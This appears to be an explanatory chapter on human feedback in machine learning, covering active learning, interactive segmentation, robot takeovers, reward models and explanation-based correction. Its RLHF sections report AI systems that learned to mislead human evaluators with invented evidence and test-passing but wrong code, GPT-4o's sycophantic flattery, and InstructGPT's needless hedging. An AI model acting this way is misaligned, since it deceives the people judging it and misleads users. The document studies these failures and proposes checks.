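*Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (Krause and Chang, 2025) describes a combined system at Google for finding ads that break its content policies. One example is clickbait. Fewer than 1% of ads are clickbait, so experts who labelled a random sample would spend nearly all their time on harmless ads.

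One process starts with a language model that has had no training on the task. The model uses a written description of clickbait to label a large set of ads as "clickbait" or "benign". Software then groups similar ads within each label into clusters. Where a clickbait cluster overlaps a benign one, the model may be confusing the two, so the software sends experts pairs of very similar ads with opposite labels. If there are too many pairs, it selects those that cover more of the range of ads. A random portion of the expert labels is used to train the model, and the rest to test it. The process repeats until the model agrees with the experts as well as they agree with each other, or until it stops improving.

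Krause and Chang tested this on an easier and a harder task with two small Gemini models, which have 1.8 billion and 3.25 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). For comparison, they trained the same models on about 100,000 labels from crowd workers. The table gives each model's agreement with experts, measured by Cohen's kappa.

| Model and task | About 100,000 crowd labels | 250 to 400 selected expert labels |
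|---|---|---|
| 1.8 billion, easier | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| 1.8 billion, harder | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 3.25 billion, easier | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| 3.25 billion, harder | 0.23 | 0.38 |

The larger model improved by 55% to 65% with a few hundred labels, and the smaller one did about as well as before. All the models stopped improving at scores far below the experts' agreement with each other, which was 0.81 on the easier task and 0.78 on the harder one. The 10,000-fold reduction in the title refers to larger models in Google's production systems, for which Krause and Chang give no scores.

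The experiment shows that a few hundred good labels can replace 100,000 poor ones, but not how much the selection contributed, because the source of the labels changed too. The crowd workers' labels agreed with the experts' at only 0.59 and 0.41, and Krause and Chang say they need label quality above 0.8 to beat crowd data reliably. Separating the two effects would take a third group of models, trained on the same number of expert labels for ads chosen in some other way. Choosing purely at random would be a weak comparison, since 400 random ads would contain about four clickbait ads at most. A fairer comparison would draw half the ads at random from those the first model classified as clickbait and half from the rest.

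### Outlining cells with fewer labels

Biologists who want to measure cells in a microscope image first have to outline each one, a task called segmentation. *Cellpose 2.0* (Pachitariu and Stringer, 2022) starts with a model trained on varied cell images. The user runs the model on one of her own images and draws the cells it missed or outlined badly. She then retrains it, which takes less than a minute, and goes on to the next image.

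On images of breast tissue, the annotator had to draw 82 cells in the first image and 32 in the second. She drew 167 outlines across five images, compared with 663 when she drew every cell, and the resulting model was nearly as accurate as the best one in the study. On a second type of image, she drew 52 of 127 cells in the first image but only 18 of 293 in the fifth. Each type took one to two hours. The evidence is thin because one person did all the drawing and each type had only three test images.

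People needed to label less here because they started with a good model and left its correct outlines alone, not because they used a rule to select images. Pachitariu and Stringer also show how quickly such a model adapts. They scored it by dividing the number of correct outlines by the total number of correct, false and missed ones. On one test image, training on four small images raised the score from 0.36 to 0.68. Training on sixteen raised it to 0.76, and using all 524 available images didn't raise it further.

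Correcting the model also showed the annotator that it always skipped nuclei without visible cytoplasm, probably because the people who labelled its original training data had skipped them. Other datasets include such nuclei, and Pachitariu and Stringer regard both conventions as valid. By the later images, many of the remaining errors were matters of judgement, and the annotator kept correcting them to her own style. In doing so she was partly deciding what counts as a cell, and no rule for selecting examples could have made that decision for her.

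Newer tools need even fewer labels, largely because they build on the Segment Anything Model, a general program for outlining objects in images. *CellSeg1* (2024) adapted it with a few dozen outlined cells from a single image, and across 19 datasets it performed comparably to models trained on more than 500 images. Densely packed cells of varied sizes worked best for training. *CellSAM* reports human-level performance on mammalian cells, yeast and bacteria with one model, which a few examples can improve further. *Foundation cell segmentation models performance on live microscopy and spatial-omics data*, a test from April 2026, compared three of the newer models with an older Cellpose model on fluorescence images. The newer models captured whole cells, while the older one often outlined little more than the nucleus.

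Selecting which images to label can still help. In *An Active Learning Pipeline for Biomedical Image Instance Segmentation*, Zhao, Zhou and Chen (2025) used CellSAM's outlines as provisional labels to train a second model without any human labelling. They then chose images with the core-set method, refined those images' labels semi-automatically, and retrained the model. It performed better than when the images were chosen at random.

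Retraining can also make a model worse. In *Segment Anything for Microscopy*, five annotators outlined organoids, which are small lab-grown tissues, with Cellpose and with a newer tool called μSAM. After retraining on the annotators' work, both tools helped them label with similar speed and accuracy. But on separate test images, the retrained Cellpose models did worse than the original and found fewer organoids, while the μSAM models improved. The researchers don't know why. An annotator who had fewer and fewer corrections to make in Cellpose could therefore have wrongly assumed that the model was improving on new images too.

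### How selection goes wrong

A poor starting model can lead to poor choices of examples in every later round. In Dasgupta's example, the data form four groups along a line, containing 45%, 5%, 5% and 45% of the points, and the model has to place a single cut-off between negative and positive. The large group on the left is negative and the large group on the right is positive, but the small group next to the left one is also positive. With ten random starting labels, there is a 35% chance that all of them come from the two large groups. The model then puts its cut-off near the middle, in the other small group, and uncertainty sampling requests labels only there. It never requests labels from the small positive group, because the model classifies that group as negative with high confidence. However many more labels are collected this way, the error rate stays at about 5%, while the best cut-off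 has an error rate of 2.5%.

Choosing examples on which models disagree can keep a group from being neglected if the comparison includes every cut-off that fits the labels so far, because some of those cut-offs classify the group as positive. Two or three similar models might all miss the group.

A selection rule may also favour examples the model can't learn from. In *Mind Your Outliers!*, Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues (2021) tested active learning on questions about photographs. Active learning had cut the number of labels needed by a factor of about ten in earlier work on sorting texts by topic and recognising objects. In this study, with five models and four datasets, a wide range of methods did no better than random sampling. The researchers traced the failure to groups of questions that the models failed to learn, such as those that require reading text in the picture or knowing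 outside facts. The models remained uncertain about these questions, so the methods kept choosing them. Active learning worked better as the researchers removed more of them from the pool.

Labellers need a way to mark an example as unanswerable. That won't catch examples that people find easy but the model can't learn, so developers should also look for types of example that the model still gets wrong after several rounds of labelling.

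Replacing the model creates another problem, because the labelled examples were chosen for the old model's weaknesses and the new model may have different ones. This matters in fields where models change quickly. Cellpose, for example, added new models and updated an existing one in June 2026. A laboratory that had labelled only the images that were difficult for an older model would have few ordinary images for training the new one. Randomly chosen examples do not have this bias and are easier to reuse.

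Selecting examples also distorts test results when the test examples come from the same selection, as they did in Krause and Chang's experiment. About 40% of their selected ads were positive, compared with fewer than 1% of real ads for clickbait. A classifier might catch 90% of clickbait and wrongly flag 5% of harmless ads. If 40% of the test ads are clickbait, 92% of the ads it flags are clickbait. If 1% are, which is closer to the rate in real traffic, the figure for the same classifier falls to 15%. A company that relied on the first figure would be surprised to find that most of the ads it blocked were legitimate.

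### Random samples as a check

To measure how well the model works on ordinary cases, the developer can set aside a random sample (a random holdout) before the first round, have people label it, and never use it for training or selection. The holdout shows whether the model has improved only on the kinds of example the rule selects. It can also reveal neglected groups like the one in Dasgupta's example, if it is large enough to contain them.

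Rare classes need a modified holdout, because 500 random ads would include at most about five clickbait ads. The developer can sample more heavily from the ads the model flags, then weight the results to correct for this. For example, if experts label one in 10 flagged ads and one in 1,000 unflagged ads, each labeled ad counts as 10 ads if it was flagged and 1,000 if it wasn't. A single missed clickbait ad then rightly has a large effect on the results, because it represents many more that nobody looked at.

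A model's score on the holdout can't show whether selecting examples was worth the effort. To find out, the developer needs to train a second model of the same kind on the same number of randomly chosen examples and test it on the same holdout. The comparison should cover several labelling budgets and starting samples, because one lucky start can make either method look good. This roughly doubles the labelling in a pilot study, but the developer can add the randomly chosen examples to the training data afterwards. If the two methods perform about equally well, random sampling is the better choice because it is simpler and its labels also suit the next model.

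Keeping part of every batch random after the pilot is also sensible. In Dasgupta's example, each randomly chosen point has a 5% chance of coming from the neglected group, so 60 of them have about a 95% chance of including at least one from that group.

### When language models can do the labelling

Language models now do some of the labelling that active learning was meant to reduce. In Krause and Chang's results, a small model with 3.25 billion parameters, trained on a few hundred expert labels, agreed with the experts almost as well as the crowd labels did (0.56 against 0.59 on one task and 0.38 against 0.41 on the other). The strongest models of 2026 are far more capable, so paying a crowd for this kind of labelling is increasingly hard to justify.

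Experts are harder to replace, and agreement is again the natural test of whether a language model can do so. Two experts independently label a random sample, and the developer checks whether the model agrees with each expert as closely as they agree with each other. If so, the model can take over routine labelling for that task. Otherwise, it can still label most of the data while the experts label the cases that a selection rule selects.

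Google also uses language models to review ads directly. *Scaling Up LLM Reviews for Google Ads Content Moderation* (Fuxman, Chia and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that groups similar ads, has a language model review one ad from each group, and applies the decision to the rest. This saves a lot of computing, but a wrong decision spreads to the whole group, so spot checks should include ads the model didn't review.

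A model's performance on familiar material is a poor guide to its performance on unusual material. *Synthetic data enables human-grade microtubule analysis with foundation models for segmentation* tested general models on microtubules, the thin filaments inside cells. With its default settings, Cellpose-SAM, one of the newer Cellpose models, found nothing in 27% of the images. SAM3, a recent version of the Segment Anything Model, did much better with the prompt "thin line" and settings tuned on ten computer-generated images. On real images it scored 0.74, against 0.80 for a person. The tuning needed no hand-drawn labels, but the human comparison was necessary to judge how good the result was.

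People should keep labelling the held-out test data even when a model labels everything else. If the same language model labels both the training and test data, its mistakes count as correct answers in both. People also have to supply the labels when the categories themselves need defining, such as when a company changes its advertising policy or a biologist decides whether a nucleus without cytoplasm counts as a cell.

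## Collecting human feedback and checking what it teaches

Labels suit tasks with one right answer, such as identifying the stage of a sleep epoch. They are much less useful for teaching a model to write a letter or a robot to plug in a cable, because there are many good ways to do either. For these tasks, people can demonstrate the work, take over when the model goes wrong, or say which of two attempts they prefer. Some systems also let people correct the model's reasons for its output.

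| Feedback | What the model gets | What it costs | When people can give it reliably |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | The right answer for one example | One judgement, which may take seconds or hours | They know the answer and the categories are clear |
| Demonstration | One complete good attempt | Doing the whole task | They can do the task well themselves |
| Live takeover | What to do after the model's own mistakes | Somebody's attention throughout training | The task is slow enough to interrupt |
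| Preference | Which of two attempts is better | Reading or watching both | They can recognise good work and notice its faults |

A skilled person rarely makes the mistakes of a half-trained model, so her demonstrations seldom show how to recover from them. One small mistake then puts the model in an unfamiliar situation, where it is more likely to make another. Adding demonstrations doesn't always help. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, used imitation to train a robot to flip an object in a pan, and it succeeded 47% of the time after 20 demonstrations and 46% after 200. Takeovers can supply the missing examples of recovery because the person acts from wherever the model's mistakes have led.

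Preferences require the least skill from the people giving feedback. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used them to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. People can easily recognise a backflip, even though they would find it hard to demonstrate one in such a body. The researchers also found that people were more consistent when comparing two video clips than when scoring one. However, each comparison gives the model little information, because it doesn't show what was wrong with the worse attempt or whether the better one was any good.

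### Taking over from a robot

Luo and colleagues built a system called HIL-SERL, which teaches robot arms to do jobs such as inserting a memory card or fitting part of a car dashboard. It uses reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error: the software adjusts the model so that actions leading to a higher reward become more likely. People contribute labels, demonstrations and takeovers:

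1. An operator steers the arm with a 3D mouse and collects about 200 examples of success and 1,000 of failure, which takes around five minutes. These train a classifier that judges from camera images whether the task is complete, usually with more than 95% accuracy. The robot earns a reward only when the classifier detects success.
2. The operator records 20 to 30 demonstrations.
3. The robot practises while the operator watches. If the arm gets stuck or is heading for trouble, she steers it for a moment and then lets go.
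4. The software keeps her corrections with the demonstrations, and also with the robot's own experience. It trains on equal amounts from the two collections, so a small number of human actions keeps a large influence.
5. She steps in less often as the robot improves, and eventually not at all.

Short, specific corrections worked best. If the operator repeatedly steers the arm all the way to success early in training, the software overestimates the robot's chance of succeeding from that situation, because the success came from the operator.

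Training took between 1 and 2.5 hours for most tasks and six hours for fitting a timing belt. The trained robot then succeeded in all 100 attempts on each of 12 tasks. Models trained by imitation succeeded in 49.7% of attempts on average, although they had a comparable number of demonstrations and takeovers for ten of the tasks and extra demonstrations instead for the other two. They were also slower, taking 9.6 seconds per attempt compared with 5.4. A robot trained by imitation copies the operator's hesitations as well as her skill, while reinforcement learning favours quicker ways to succeed because it gives later rewards less weight.

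Luo and colleagues also removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered. The table shows success rates on three tasks.

| Training method | Memory card | Dashboard | Flipping an object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Reinforcement learning, 200 demonstrations, no takeovers | 48% | 0% | 100% |
| Reinforcement learning, no demonstrations or takeovers | 0% | 0% | 0% |
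| Imitation (with takeovers on the first two tasks) | 29% | 41% | 46% |

Takeovers turned complete failure into complete success on the dashboard task, but they weren't needed for flipping the object. Three rival reinforcement-learning methods, each given 200 demonstrations, succeeded at most 18% of the time on the dashboard. In another task, the robot used a whip to knock one block out of a Jenga tower. Correcting the robot during training would have been impractical, so the researchers relied on 30 demonstrations.

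A perfect score in 100 attempts is strong evidence, but a robot that fails 3% of the time would still get one in about one of every 20 such tests. The success rate during training is a poorer guide because it includes attempts that the operator rescued. Developers should therefore measure how often the robot succeeds without the operator's help, and also track how often she takes over. The takeover rate fell to zero with HIL-SERL but did not fall consistently with imitation.

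The main drawback is that a person must watch the whole training session, but she sees each failure as it happens and learns which situations the robot can't handle. Newer systems work in a similar way. *ReF-HIL* (2026) starts with 20 demonstrations and then adds corrections made with a 3D mouse. *Semantics-to-Contact* (2026) criticises this line of work for making the robot learn the entire task by reinforcement learning and for not explicitly handling changes in its camera images.

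### Turning preferences into a score

A person can watch every attempt when a model practices for an hour or two, but some models need thousands of hours of practice. Christiano and colleagues solved this by training a second model, called a reward model, to predict what people would prefer. The reward model could then score far more attempts than anyone could watch.

Their raters watched pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and usually answered within three to five seconds. They could choose a clip, call the two equally good, or say that they couldn't compare them, in which case the researchers discarded the pair. The reward model gives each clip a score *r*, and the difference between two scores determines the probability that a person prefers clip A to clip B:

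$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

This is the logistic function. Equal scores give 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, a difference of 2 gives 88%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Chess ratings work in much the same way, using the gap between two players' ratings to predict who will win.

The scores start arbitrary, and training adjusts them to reduce a penalty for poor predictions. The penalty for each comparison is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the reward model gave to the rater's choice. Suppose clip A scores 1 point more than clip B. If the rater chooses A, the penalty is −ln 0.73, or about 0.31. If she chooses B, it is −ln 0.27, or about 1.31, and training moves the two scores closer together. If 73 out of 100 raters choose A, the total penalty is lowest when the scores differ by about 1 point.

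Only differences between scores matter in this formula. Adding 10 points to every score would leave the predictions unchanged, so an output with a high score is better than the alternatives but may still be bad. The formula also does not distinguish weak preferences from disagreement. A 73% preference for A could mean that everyone finds the two outputs almost equal, or that 73% of people strongly prefer A and the rest strongly prefer B.

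People sometimes press the wrong button, even when the choice is obvious. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming that 10% of answers are random. Even when one option scores far higher than the other, their model therefore predicts that people will choose it only 95% of the time, so a single slip doesn't distort the scores much.

With 700 comparisons per task, simulated robots did nearly as well as when trained on the task's real reward. The backflip took 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a person's time. Results on Atari video games were more mixed, even with 5,500 comparisons per game. In one game, Q*bert, the model never got past the first level with human feedback, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing. Five thousand comparisons took about five hours, which would cost $36 at the US minimum wage, and the computing cost about $25. The researchers chose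 pairs of clips on which several reward models disagreed, a form of query by committee, but in some tasks this worked less well than choosing at random.

### Training the main model on the score

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied this method to GPT-3, a language model that could continue a text but often ignored instructions. They called the result InstructGPT. About 40 contractors supplied the feedback:

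1. The contractors wrote good responses to prompts, and GPT-3 learned to imitate them. This stage used about 13,000 prompts.
2. For another 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked between four and nine responses from best to worst. Ranking four responses gives six pairs, and ranking nine gives 36. These pairs trained the reward model.
3. The main model answered 31,000 prompts for which there were no human labels. The reward model scored each answer, and reinforcement learning made high-scoring answers more likely.

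The third stage can go wrong because the main model produces new kinds of output as it changes, while the reward model is reliable only for outputs similar to those people have compared. Christiano and colleagues saw this in Pong when they collected all the comparisons at the start of training. The model sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so its rallies were very long. Collecting new comparisons during training reduces the problem.

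InstructGPT had another safeguard, which was a penalty for moving too far from the model produced in the first stage. For a prompt *x* and an answer *y*, training maximises the average of

$$r(x,y) - \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

Here π₀ is the probability of the answer before reinforcement learning, π is its probability now, and β sets the strength of the penalty. In the ideal solution, π is proportional to π₀ multiplied by *e* to the power *r*/β.

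Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, A and B, that are equally likely at first, and A scores 1 point more than B. If the penalty weight β is 1, the trained model gives A 73% of the time, which matches how the raters were split. If β is 0.1, A becomes about 22,000 (*e*¹⁰) times as likely as B, so the model almost always gives A, even though only 73% of raters preferred it. Real training rarely reaches the ideal solution, but a weaker penalty pushes it in this direction.

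The raters preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time, and they even preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. When a task required sticking to a given text, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. The reinforcement learning took less than 2% of the computing used to train GPT-3 originally.

InstructGPT also learned unwanted habits. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it answered that there were too many unpredictable factors to say. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that it hedged partly because they had told raters to reward humility.

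### How developers use human feedback in 2026

Human preferences are now one of several sources of reward. In mathematics and programming, software can often check an answer against a known solution. For more open-ended tasks, *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes the growing use of rubrics, lists of criteria such as "mentions the main side effect". A language model judges the answer on each criterion, and software combines the results into one score.

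Language models can also supply the preferences, sometimes guided by written principles. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) presents this as a way to avoid slow human labelling. It also covers direct preference optimisation, which trains the main model on comparisons without a separate reinforcement-learning stage. According to the survey, automatic checks are cheaper and less subjective than rubrics for mathematics and code, while rubrics are most useful for qualities such as safety or clarity of explanation.

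Preferences are still one of the two main kinds of feedback, along with rubrics, wherever answers can't be checked automatically, according to *JudgmentBench* (2026). Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5 lists preference data used in reinforcement learning. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that such data are hard to replace because nobody can write down a precise formula for what people want from a model.

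A rubric is more transparent than a preference score because a developer can see which criterion an answer failed. But somebody still has to choose the right criteria. *JudgmentBench* notes that much of the research assumes that rubrics generated from model answers are about as informative as those written by experts. If a rubric for medical advice leaves out drug interactions, judging more answers with it won't reveal the omission. As automatic judges take over routine scoring, human effort is more useful for writing criteria and checking the judges.

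### Errors that raters share

A common response to unreliable raters is to ask several of them. Suppose five people each answer a yes-or-no question, are each right 80% of the time, and make their mistakes independently. The probability that at least three are right is

$$10(0.8)^3(0.2)^2 + 5(0.8)^4(0.2) + (0.8)^5 \approx 0.94$$

If five raters are each independently right 80% of the time, the majority is right 94% of the time. But suppose that everybody gets the same 15% of the questions wrong, and that on the rest each rater is independently right 94% of the time. Each rater is still right 80% of the time overall, but the majority of five is right only 85% of the time. Asking a thousand people wouldn't raise this figure, because they would all get those same questions wrong.

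A developer who looked only at agreement between raters would choose the group with the less accurate majority. Two of the independent raters agree on 68% of the questions, while two raters with shared mistakes agree on 91%.

Reward models have the same weakness. Raters' random mistakes largely cancel out over thousands of comparisons, but shared mistakes form a pattern that the reward model can learn. If raters tend to believe confident answers, the reward model will give confident answers higher scores, and reinforcement learning will produce more of them, whether or not the answers are right.

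*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this happens to real people. In one task, a model read a question about a long story, chose between two answers and argued for its choice. Evaluators could consult the story and had three minutes to decide whether the model's choice was right. In the other task, the model wrote a program. Evaluators with programming experience had ten minutes to judge it and could run their own tests.

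For the stories, the researchers trained the model with two reward models, both based on human judgements. For the programs, they based the reward on how evaluators worked. Evaluators in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded the model when its program passed the two easiest tests for the problem. A program counted as correct only if it passed all the tests for its problem, which averaged 34.

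| | Stories, task-specific reward model | Stories, general reward model | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increase in approval by evaluators | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Wrong answers that evaluators approved, before training | 41.0% | 46.7% | 29.6% |
| Wrong answers that evaluators approved, after training | 65.1% | 70.2% | 47.9% |

The answers hardly became more correct in any of the three cases. Evaluators spent at least as long on the trained model's answers as on the earlier ones, and they earned more when they judged correctly. In the first case, their overall error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5%, which is worse than random guessing. Voting would not have helped, because if five independent raters are each right 41.5% of the time, the majority is right only about 34% of the time.

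After training, the models' arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and evaluators found the invented evidence in them more convincing. The wrong programs became harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote. One passed 27% of the full set of tests, while the untrained model's program passed 58%. It still looked better because the untrained model's program failed the evaluators' first test.

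These results need a serious qualification. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the code had cut the stories short during training. In about 86% to 88% of cases, the model couldn't have worked out the right answer from what was left. The reward models were given none of the story, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but had no way to check it.

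Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, using complete stories, a newer language model and a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the stories again and kept the other changes, the model learned little, but accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose. The original effect therefore did not come from the missing text alone. They did not repeat the study with human evaluators or retrain the models in the other two cases. In the programming task, they found a milder version of the problem, with about a third of the prompts cut short.

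The original experiment still shows that people can become worse judges of a model after it has trained on a flawed reward, but it is weak evidence of how often this happens in ordinary training, where the reward model normally has the information needed to judge an answer. The lead author replied that limited information is a realistic part of human evaluation. That is fair for raters in a hurry, but the original paper should have mentioned that the reward model had no access to the story. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say that this has already happened in products trained on user feedback.

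### The GPT-4o rollback

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. The updated model flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. By Sunday 27 April the company had seen that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

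The update had added a reward based on users clicking thumbs up or thumbs down. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. A thumbs down often identifies a bad answer, but people like it when others agree with them, so their clicks share a bias that adding more users does not remove. OpenAI's assessment was an early one, and the company did not report retraining the model without the thumbs data to measure the effect. Changes to how the model used its memory of past conversations may also have contributed to the sycophancy.

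In trials before release, a small number of users seemed to like the new model. But those trials relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks that had gone into training, so a model that had learned to win approval by flattery would do well in them. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead because of the positive results from users. It later called this the wrong decision.

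OpenAI then added tests for sycophancy and committed to blocking releases over behaviour problems, even if the measurements look good and the only evidence is testers' impressions. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, had blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight. That change should help with advice that people come to regret, but it won't help with advice that is wrong in ways they never discover.

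### Checking the feedback

The most direct check is to mix items with known answers into those that people rate, without telling the raters which they are. Experts verify these items in advance, with no time limit and with access to everything they need. The key figure is the share of wrong answers that raters approve, measured separately for each version of the model. In the programming experiment by Wen and colleagues, this share rose from 30% to 48%. About 100 wrong answers from each version would usually be enough to detect a rise that large.

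The wrong answers used to test raters have to come from the current model. Mistakes from an older version may be too easy to spot, so raters could catch those and still miss the new ones. The tests also show which raters are careless or malicious, so the developer can give their feedback less weight. If even careful raters miss the errors, they need more time, better information or an AI assistant that points out possible faults.

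Questions of taste or values may have no right answer to verify, so the developer should compare the preferences of different groups. Suppose 80% of raters belong to a group that prefers answer A nine times out of ten, and the other 20% to a group that prefers it one time in ten. Overall, A wins 74% of the time. The reward model then learns a difference of about 1 in A's favour, just as it would if every rater chose A 74% of the time. Reinforcement learning with a weak penalty would give nearly everybody answer A, including the group that dislikes it.

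InstructGPT's raters agreed with each other about 73% of the time. To test whether their preferences generalized to other raters, Ouyang and colleagues divided them into five groups, trained a reward model on four and tested it on the fifth. The model predicted the new group's choices 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the raters it was trained on. The small drop is reassuring, but all the raters came from the same pool of contractors, mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia. Most comparisons had only one rater, so nobody could tell which answers people disagreed about. Having several people from each group rate a random sample of the items would reveal such disagreements at modest cost.

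Some outcomes are invisible to every rater. The standard versions of the simulated robot tasks penalise large torques, the twisting forces at the joints, because a robot shouldn't use more force than it needs. Christiano and colleagues removed the penalty because raters could not see torque in a video. On a real robot, the developer would have to measure torque with sensors and add a penalty for it to the reward. Programs need hidden tests because raters cannot see every failure. For advice about health or money, the developer may need to find out weeks later what people did and how it turned out. That is slow and raises privacy concerns, but a small random sample of cases would show whether the answers people liked also helped them.

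## Letting people inspect and correct the model's reasons

A model can give the right answer for the wrong reason, and feedback on its answers won't reveal this. In *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons* (2020), Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues trained a neural network to tell healthy sugar-beet leaves from leaves infected with a fungus. They laid small discs of leaf on agar, a nutrient gel, and photographed them with a hyperspectral camera, which records many more wavelengths than an ordinary one. The network was 99% accurate, which was suspicious because only about half of the infected samples had visible spots.

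The researchers then made a heat map of each image to show which areas most influenced the prediction. For infected samples, the main influence was the agar gel, which reflected light differently on the infected plates. Researchers call a feature a shortcut if it predicts the answer in the training data but may not do so elsewhere. Sugar beet fields contain no agar, so the 99% score was weak evidence of how well the network would work on a farm.

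Explanatory interactive learning adds a person who can correct this:

1. The model makes a prediction, and software shows which parts of the input influenced it.
2. The person checks both the answer and the explanation.
3. If the answer is right but the explanation is wrong, she marks the parts that should not matter.
4. The developer retrains the model so that it depends less on those parts.

A person inspecting the model's reasons only has to recognise a wrong one. That helps in research where even experts can't be sure what an early infection looks like.

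### A penalty for relying on marked pixels

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, worked out how to use the marks in training. Apart from a standard term that keeps the model's parameters small, their method minimises

$$\underbrace{-\sum_{n}\sum_{k} y_{nk}\ln \hat{y}_{nk}}_{\text{prediction error}} \;+\; \lambda\,\underbrace{\sum_{n}\sum_{d}\left(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_{k}\ln \hat{y}_{nk}\right)^{2}}_{\text{sensitivity to marked inputs}}$$

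Here *n* counts the images, *d* the pixels and *k* the classes. The first part is the same −ln *p* penalty that trains reward models, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the right answer. In the second part, *A* is 1 for pixels somebody marked as irrelevant and 0 for the rest. The derivative, called the input gradient, measures how much the model's log probabilities would change if pixel *x* became slightly brighter. The second part does not penalize sensitivity to unmarked pixels.

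The penalty weight λ sets how much training accuracy the developer will give up to make the model ignore the marked pixels. Suppose training could produce three models. One relies on the background and assigns the right answer a probability of 95%, one relies mostly on the leaf and assigns 80%, and one ignores the image and assigns 50%. The table shows each model's total penalty for one image, with the lowest in bold.

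| Model | Error | Squared sensitivity | Total, λ = 0.01 | Total, λ = 1 | Total, λ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the background | 0.05 | 2.0 | **0.07** | 2.05 | 200.05 |
| Uses mostly the leaf | 0.22 | 0.1 | 0.22 | **0.32** | 10.22 |
| Guesses | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 | **0.69** |

The model keeps using the shortcut if the weight λ is too small and learns nothing if λ is too large. Developers usually choose such settings by accuracy on validation data, but the validation images may contain the same shortcut, which would lead them to choose too small a weight. Ross and colleagues recommend increasing λ until the two parts of the formula are about equal, and found that a tenfold error in λ made little difference.

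The researchers tested the method on handwritten digits with a small grey square in one corner. The shade of the square indicated the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. The uncorrected network scored 99.6% on the training images and 55% on the test images. After the researchers marked the squares, it scored about 96% on the test images, as well as the same network trained on digits without squares. In a simpler task, marking only 50 examples (0.2% of the data) was enough if every training batch included some of them.

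When nobody knows what to mark, software can train a second model with a penalty for relying on whatever the first model relied on most, then repeat the process. An expert chooses among the resulting models. On the digits, the second model had already recovered the lost accuracy.

### What correction did for the plant classifier

A plant physiologist decided that the background was never a valid reason for a prediction, so Schramowski and colleagues marked everything outside the leaf in every image. They retrained the network with a version of the penalty. Accuracy in the table is the average of the accuracies on healthy and infected samples, so guessing scores 50%.

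| Test images | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Original background | 99% | 95% |
| Background replaced with the average background colour | 81% | 87% |
| Background replaced with the average colour of the whole image | 50% | 82% |

The loss of four points on the original images is acceptable, since the shortcut had inflated the first score. The correction was less successful with ordinary colour images. Accuracy fell from 89% to 87%, but the network kept using the background at every penalty weight the researchers tried, from 0.1 to 1,000. Those images contain only three of the wavelengths, so the leaf probably held too little information.

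If a model has no gradients to penalise, the developer can add copies of an image with the same label and the marked part randomised, so that the marked part no longer predicts the label. On pictures of clothing with decoy squares, one altered copy per image raised test accuracy from 48% to 82%. Three copies raised it to 85%, the same as with the gradient penalty. The marks in that test came from a simulated user who never made a mistake.

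### Correcting a model word by word

Words are easier for most people to judge than single pixels. For *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (2015), Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues built a program that looks like an email reader and sorts messages into two folders, hockey and baseball. For each message, it shows the words behind the prediction, with more influential words in larger type. It also shows the number of messages in each folder, which affects the prediction. Users can add words, remove them, or drag a bar to change a word's weight. The predictions update at once, and an undo button lets users reverse corrections that make them worse.

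Kulesza and colleagues call this explanatory debugging. Their naive Bayes classifier multiplies the evidence from each word, so the display can show the quantities used in the calculation. A heat map of a neural network is a much rougher summary of how the network reaches its output.

In the experiment, 77 people with little or no programming experience had 30 minutes to improve a classifier that started with ten labelled messages. Forty used the full program, and 37 used a version that only let them label messages. The table gives the classifiers' F1 score, which ranges from 0 to 1 and combines two measures: how many of the messages the classifier puts in a folder belong there, and how many of the messages that belong there it finds.

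| | Explanations and word corrections | Labels only |
|---|---|---|
| Messages labelled | 47 | 182 |
| F1 with a limited set of words | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| F1 with all words from the labelled messages | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Score for understanding the classifier, out of 24 | 15.8 | 10.4 |

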